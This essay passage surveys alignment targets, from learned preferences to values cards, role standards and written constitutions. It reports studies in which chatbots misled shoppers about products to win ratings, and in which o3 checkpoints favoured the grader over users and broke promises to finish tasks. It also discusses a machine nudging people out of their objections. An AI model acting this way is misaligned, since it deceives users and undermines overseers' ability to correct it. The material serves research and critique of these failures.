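Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let raters see the likely consequences of a conversation before judging it. They trained small Llama chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger Llama model playing both the customers and the raters. In the standard version, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the customers' decisions fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to invent good product features and leave out bad ones.

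In the new version, the larger model first simulated what the customer would buy and whether it would meet her needs, then gave a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising her hopes. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the inaccuracies.

Two hundred people then tried the trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met it. Buyers could then return the item. Buying nothing had a value of 0, and buying something unsuitable had a value of −1. The value of buying a suitable item was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

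| | Rated at once in training | Rated after simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, the ratings didn't distinguish the chatbot that misled people from the one that didn't. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate approval, at least for advice about facts that the customer can't check.

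The study is weaker evidence about preferences, because the researchers gave each participant a requirement and measured success against it. No participant discovered in hindsight that a required feature, such as 8K, didn't matter to them. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so their second ratings could not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Hindsight can also be unfair to good advice, because a sensible gamble sometimes loses and someone who sees only the loss may blame the adviser. Simulating many outcomes would help with this.

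Hindsight is also a poor check when the consequences change the person who looks back on them, as Bob's conversion did.

### Learning what the grader wants

Even accurate ratings can train a model to pursue the wrong goal. The model may learn to do what the rater wants, or it may learn to predict what will score well and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the ratings are accurate.

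In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model tries to satisfy its grader or its users. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the automated grader that scores a model's code prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well, so if each copy uses the kind it believes the grader prefers, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that read them in its instructions might suspect a test.

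They applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law included as a control. When the documents described conflicts among users, leadership and the law instead, the results changed much less between stages. The trend was uncertain on some tests.

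A further experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, while in the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
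|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late one.

The method has some bias. Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's incomplete training. A constant bias would not explain why the lean grew between early and late o3.

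The grader in this experiment was a program, so the result doesn't show that models trained on human comparisons put their raters' preferences above everyone else's. But the result matters for every check in this section. If developers reward a model for good answers on reflective surveys, or for good ratings in hindsight, the survey or rating becomes the new grader, and a model that tracks graders will do well on it for that reason alone. Developers therefore need to keep some checks out of training, and even those may fail if the model can recognise them.

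### Whether judgements are just more behaviour

A defender of choices as the target can accept all of this evidence, because filling in a survey, complaining about a pantry and paying for a time limit are also things people choose to do. Russell counts requests and commands as evidence of preferences, so a machine built on his principles would learn from the owner's complaints as well as from the Doritos he eats. The audits are evidence against machines that learn only from clicks, and Russell criticised those machines himself.

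The inversion problem is also compatible with treating preferences as dispositions to choose. In a note, Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. On that definition, the designer uses one kind of behaviour to infer a disposition to another kind. The campus experiment also compares one set of choices with another.

This defence is partly right, because none of the checks proves that an evaluation exists over and above everything a person would do or say. But when the empty bags and the complaints conflict, the machine has to decide how much weight to give each, and counting both as behaviour doesn't help it decide. Researchers who distrust clicks do so because they think haste or temptation produced them. That is a claim about where a choice came from and whether it reflects what the person cares about, which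 is what a machine should try to find out under the evidential reading.

This doesn't mean the machine should simply believe what people say. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, and people may say they want less TikTok because it sounds sensible. In the campus experiment, students' survey answers tended to agree with what they would pay, but the totals differed. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would rather live in a world without the platform. Instagram was therefore the less wanted of the two judging by what users said, but TikTok was less wanted judging by what they would pay to switch the platform off on campus for four weeks.

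## Aiming at evaluations or agreed standards instead

Clicks, ratings and survey answers are imperfect signs of what people care about, and some researchers have concluded that an AI system should aim at something other than preferences. In 2020 Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* distinguished six possible targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. When Russell defines preferences as choices between films of complete futures, he is describing something like ideal preferences, though his machine would learn mostly from revealed ones. Gabriel favoured principles that combine the six. He thought the hard part was finding principles that people with different moral beliefs would accept as fair, which doesn't require knowing whose beliefs are true.

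Most technical work continued to use preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. It found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 87 per cent used methods that involved maximising some measure of utility.

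These figures probably overstate how far preferences dominate the field, because all the papers date from 2016 to 2024 and cite at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training AI systems on human comparisons. Smart and colleagues report that their readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time, but the 15 agreement rates they list average about 70 per cent. Agreement was 86 per cent on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 51 per cent on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Their finding that 53 per cent of papers treated values as fixed is therefore weak evidence.

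### Preferences inside mental models

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes. In 2019, Armstrong set out a research agenda for looking inside the person. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions.

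Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists in someone's mental model of a situation and compares two versions of it that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It also has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels about the difference. The machine would build a utility function from these in four steps:

1. Bring out partial preferences with short hypothetical questions.
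2. Group similar ones and extend them to new situations, so that a fear of being mugged in an alley becomes a general aversion to violence and theft.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up by weight.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect the person's preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

The questions have to be short because a long description can create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Russell's films, which amount to living a whole life, are about as far from a short question as possible. Armstrong would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, where people's usual concepts may no longer work.

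Take the man who stays in his home town because leaving frightens him. Suppose his judgement that he would live better elsewhere has a weight of 3 and his fear has a weight of 5, so the sum favours staying by 2. But he also wishes the fear influenced him less. If this wish halves the fear's weight, the sum favours leaving by 0.5. If it reduces the weight by only a third, to about 3.3, the sum still favours staying, so the machine should help him stay. Armstrong admits that the method leaves many such details open and hopes that every reasonable version will avoid disasters, but even if he is right, that would not settle how the machine should advise this man.

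The method deals well with false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine records the wishes for happiness and respect, and steers him elsewhere if he is wrong about the effects. The method does not correct bad aims, so a cruel person would get a cruel utility function.

Armstrong acknowledges that treating partial preferences as the real ones is an assumption, and that the machine would construct the utility function, not discover it. He also expects many people to answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggested that if the function seemed safe, we might want the machine to nudge the person's preferences subtly towards it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't let people object and change the function. The reader seems right, because after so many debatable steps, an objection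 is some of the best evidence that a step went wrong, and a machine that talked people out of objecting would destroy that evidence.

A more basic difficulty is finding partial preferences in a brain. Someone would have to identify the brain states that stand for "I" and "rich". Armstrong proposes to test candidate states by how well they predict the things they are supposed to stand for, and imagines using a much better brain scanner than any available when he wrote. Neuroscientists can find activity that rises with how much a hungry person will pay for a snack, but they are far from being able to tell from brain activity what she is comparing with what, or which other things she is holding constant. For now, the method has to rely on what people say when they have no reason to lie, which Armstrong accepts as a substitute.

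Step 2 is also harder than it looks. One critic gave the example of a preference for happy conscious experience. To extend this preference to every possible future, the machine would have to know which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. He later worked on the general problem of extending concepts to new cases, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One example there is deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

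### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* begins with a test much like Russell's. A machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. She would hate that world if she knew about the genocide, but she can look at only so many pictures, and they may not show it.

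Suppose she rates a world at −100 if she sees evidence of a genocide and at 0 otherwise. If a genocide happens in a country with a free press, there is a 10 per cent chance that the pictures include a news report of mass graves, so the world's average rating is −10. If the country has no free press, the average is 0, the same as for a world without any killing. A machine that learns from her rankings will rank closing the newspapers as highly as stopping the genocide, and closing them may be easier.

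Asking her to rank the machine's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. She can't foresee everything an action will lead to, and she may lack the concepts to understand the action itself. Someone in the Middle Ages, for example, would have lacked the concepts to understand a machine's proposal for genetic engineering.

Wentworth argues that the problem arises because people care about things in their own model of the world, most of which they infer and never observe. For example, they want others to be happy, not just to look happy. To serve them, a machine has to find the things in its own model that correspond to the things in theirs. This should be feasible for trees, because trees form a repeating pattern that anything with a good model of the Earth would notice. But some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and if ghosts don't exist, there is nothing for the machine to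 make happy.

In a reply to the essay, one reader suggested that the machine should learn how people themselves want such cases handled, since people have often found out that something they valued doesn't exist. Someone who wanted her grandmother's ghost to be at peace might, on learning that there are no ghosts, still want the grave looked after, while someone else might stop caring. This seems the right approach, but it turns a question about what corresponds to what into one about what people would want if they knew more, which has all the difficulties of choosing the conditions.

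The genocide also raises a problem for the two-film test. A complete future includes the killing, but a viewer could easily miss it in a film of the whole world. The film-maker has to draw her attention to it, and so has to know in advance that she would care. In principle, the film-maker could instead point out one thing after another and see which of them changed her choice, but there are far too many things to point out.

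### Values cards and the moral graph

A designer who can't read evaluations in the brain can ask people to put them into words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and politics. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria for choosing that are not merely means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it shows what matters to her about the evening.

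Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If he offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices he had made himself and what he had paid attention to. It summarised the results on a values card, which he could edit until he was satisfied. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants. Opposed slogans sometimes led to criteria that don't conflict. For example, ChatGPT could both help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to, as one participant wanted, and let her make her own choice without pushing an agenda, as another wanted.

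GPT-4 then wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers counted a value as wiser if it made clear what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old card to the new one. The result was a "moral graph" with 85 cards and 100 arrows.

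They used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the best card for a situation. It passes support along the arrows from card to card. Suppose ten of twelve people judge card A wiser than card B, and three of four judge card D wiser than card A. A simple vote count puts A first, but PageRank puts D first because D inherits the support for A. This can raise cards that reflect expertise. The card produced most often by women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count. PageRank can also give a few people a lot of influence, as in the example, where only three votes for D put it first.

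Participants liked the process. About 89 per cent felt that it represented them well. When the researchers showed people their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. But there are several reasons for doubt about what the graph measures:

- GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Showing other people an equally good story about the reverse change would test this.
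- Participants chose cards written for a different question just as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to tell one situation from another.
- A card records what someone says she attends to. The trial didn't compare the cards with the choices people make.

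The method also has no way to resolve judgements that form a cycle, in which value A is judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The trial produced only one small cycle, but all its participants lived in one country. The trial also didn't train a model on the graph, so it can't show whether such a model would serve anyone better.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the moral graph part of a larger programme covering companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. Suppose a woman puts her career before her relationships. Her preferences look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A "thick" model of value would also represent her reasons and how they fit with what else she cares about. An assistant with such a model might find that a user who asks about healthy living wants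 vitality and joy, and has little interest in better blood test results.

They describe four ways to decide what counts as a value or a norm. A designer can:

- limit what values can be about, for instance by leaving out wealth that someone wants only as a means to something else;
- require a link to real practice, such as a community's acceptance of a norm;
- check that it works for different people and in different situations, as honesty tends to;
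- require it to improve on what it replaces, for example by correcting an oversight.

These tests can conflict. A code of honour that a village follows would pass the second and might fail the third, so the designer would still have to decide which test matters more.

The best argument for thick models is that anyone who learns preferences by asking people already relies on a theory of values, even if nobody has written it down. A machine can ask about only a few of the infinitely many pairs of options, so its designer needs a way to choose them. To find out whether someone values integrity, the machine might ask about telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but the designer can pick those questions only if she already has some idea of what integrity is. A theory of values would also partly answer the film-maker's problem, because it would suggest what to point out to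 the viewer.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist. Such models are also limited in what they could replace, because the programme aims to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, and much of an assistant's work is about tastes. For example, Alice wants lemonade on hot days, though this is not part of any ideal of living well.

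### Standards for a role

A human assistant can do a good job without a complete theory of what her employer values, because she knows what a good assistant does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI with this kind of standard. It objects to each of the four theses it lists and suggests a replacement.

| Thesis | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences | Their errors are systematic, and they construct preferences from reasons and values | Models of people with limited time and memory, and of how they weigh their values |
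| Rational action means maximising expected utility | Rational agents need not do this, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Systems that are consistent within a task, and that can reason about norms |
| An AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences | Preferences change and differ between contexts | The standard of a good assistant, or whatever other role the system has |
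| An AI system serving many people should maximise their combined preferences | There is no agreed way to compare different people's preferences | Standards that the people affected negotiate |

The second row matters for safety. Suppose an assistant typically scores 4 on a hard task and 9 on an easy one, and aims for the highest total over all its tasks. It then gains 5 points whenever it persuades its user to replace a hard task with an easy one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes giving the assistant a complete ranking of the ways to carry out a given series of tasks, but no preference between futures in which the user sets different tasks. The assistant would then have no reason to influence what the user asks for. Nobody yet knows how to build this into a large system reliably.

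The proposed ideal of a good assistant covers several of the hard cases. The assistant stays aware that it may be wrong about what the user wants. When Nadia can't choose between law and music, it helps her find out more without pretending to know which is better. It understands that a person's values can take priority over immediate requests, so it has reason to help the unwilling addict stay off the drug. It also refuses to harm other people on its user's behalf.

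Evaluations or agreed standards describe one part of current practice better than preferences do. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like for themselves. A rater who hates cooking can still recognise a clear recipe. The rater's comparisons are then evidence about a standard for recipes, and the target is that standard rather than anyone's preferences.

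But a standard of conduct doesn't tell the assistant what its user cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so it must decide whether to go by choices or by evaluations. Under the ideal, values can come first, which favours evaluations, but the assistant has to identify them. People also disagree about the assistant's role. A good butler pours the drink his employer asks for, but a good nurse may refuse to. Professions have had a long time to settle such questions, while general-purpose AI assistants are new.

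For systems that affect many people, the proposal is that those people negotiate the standards. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement could give the copyright holders a veto. If people can't agree and a system affects only its own users, each group can run its own version. When real negotiation is impractical, developers could follow the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Developers would then again have to choose the conditions for the hypothetical agreement, and would also have to specify what happens to each side if the talks fail.

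### What developers write down

Some AI developers already publish standards for how their models should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgements replace many of the human comparisons in training. OpenAI publishes its standards in a document called the Model Spec. Texts like these resemble a job description more than a record of any one user's preferences.

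*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* counts Constitutional AI as a step towards its own proposal. Edelman and colleagues are more critical of both approaches, which they call "values-as-text". In their example, a model has been instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing might help him learn, and explaining the ideas would do some of each. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right. The statement "The AI should be fun", produced by an attempt to draw up principles with the public, gives even less guidance.

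The objection is strong against short lists of slogans but weaker against written standards in general, because a document can also include priorities, reasons and worked examples. Edelman and colleagues exempt law, which is largely text, from the criticism because it comes with precedents and methods of interpretation. Most good tutors could also deal with the student without a formal model of helpfulness. But they can't easily prove in advance that they will deal with the next hundred students consistently, and this is the stronger part of the case for more structure.

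### Russell's case against putting in values

Russell thinks that much of this misunderstands the task. When people ask whose values he wants to put into machines, he replies that putting in values is "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid" (quoted in Gardels, *Human-Compatible AI*), because they are so hard to get right and an error could be catastrophic. He uses "value" in the technical sense, for how desirable anything is. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and points out that they could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He also thinks machines don't have to solve moral dilemmas, because they could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe.

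Modeling each person's preferences separately has an advantage over using a single moral graph. If two women ask the same question in the same situation, the graph recommends the same value for both, even if one of them doesn't share it. Separate models let an AI treat them differently. They can also serve a woman who has never put her values into words and would be bad at it, and nobody has to decide whether her wishes are noble enough to count.

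But Russell's machine also needs its designers to judge which conditions of choice count, which patterns in behaviour are mistakes, and how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Russell told Gardels that a simple utilitarian machine, which maximises the sum of everyone's utility, would automatically reflect the variety of people's values. He added that your right to life overrides, "every time", someone's religious belief that you must be killed. A simple sum doesn't guarantee this. If your death would take 1,000,000 units of utility from you and give 1 unit to each believer, the sum favours killing you once there are more than a million believers. To protect you every time, the designers would have to build a right to life into the machine.

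So the choice is about which kinds of values to build into an AI. Rules for interpreting people and protecting them from one another leave each person freer to choose how to live than a list of good ways to live would. This is a reason to prefer Russell's approach to a detailed moral code, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to role standards, which are largely rules of this kind.

Knowing what someone wants also does not give you the right to act on it. A doctor may be sure that an operation would serve everything her patient cares about, but she still needs his consent. A rule that a machine must always accept a refusal would protect its users in the same way, however the machine defines preferences. Much of the fear of imposing values is about this right to refuse, and people can keep it even if the machine aims at something other than their choices.

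### What learning from behaviour can establish

A defender of preferences can also argue that it might be simpler to make people's choices themselves the target, because the machine has to learn about any target from what people do and say. Values cards come from interviews, the arrows between them come from votes, and Armstrong's weights would come mostly from answers to questions.

The premise is nearly true, at least until brain scans can show much more than they do now, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Having pots as evidence doesn't limit archaeologists to studying pots. Similarly, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the preferences that researchers collect as "information" about what people truly care about.

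The argument would also count against Russell's own target. If a machine could serve only what it can observe, it would have to serve people's actual choices, including Lee Sedol's losing move. A machine cannot observe a choice between complete futures any more than it can observe an evaluation, so it has to infer either one from a small sample of behaviour. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem, since people care about much more than their actions can show.

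*The Pointers Problem* illustrates the gap with someone who cares about the happiness of a stranger whom nothing she does will ever affect. Two women could make the same choices all their lives even though only one of them cares about the stranger. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that if each had a button that made the stranger happy, like the Weather Watchers' switch, only the woman who cares would press it. This saves the constitutive reading, but the need to learn from behaviour gives a machine no reason to ignore whatever in that woman would make her press the button. The need to learn from behaviour supports only the evidential reading, on which choices are signs of a preference.

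The argument does set a condition for any alternative, which is that what a person says or does must be able to count against the values a machine attributes to her. Otherwise, nobody could correct the machine. Armstrong's proposal would fail this condition if the machine talked people out of their objections. Values cards do better because people can edit them, and they would do better still if a person's later choices could prompt a review of her card. For example, if a woman's card says that she cares about hearing both sides but she never asks for the other side, the machine should show her the card again and ask whether it is right.
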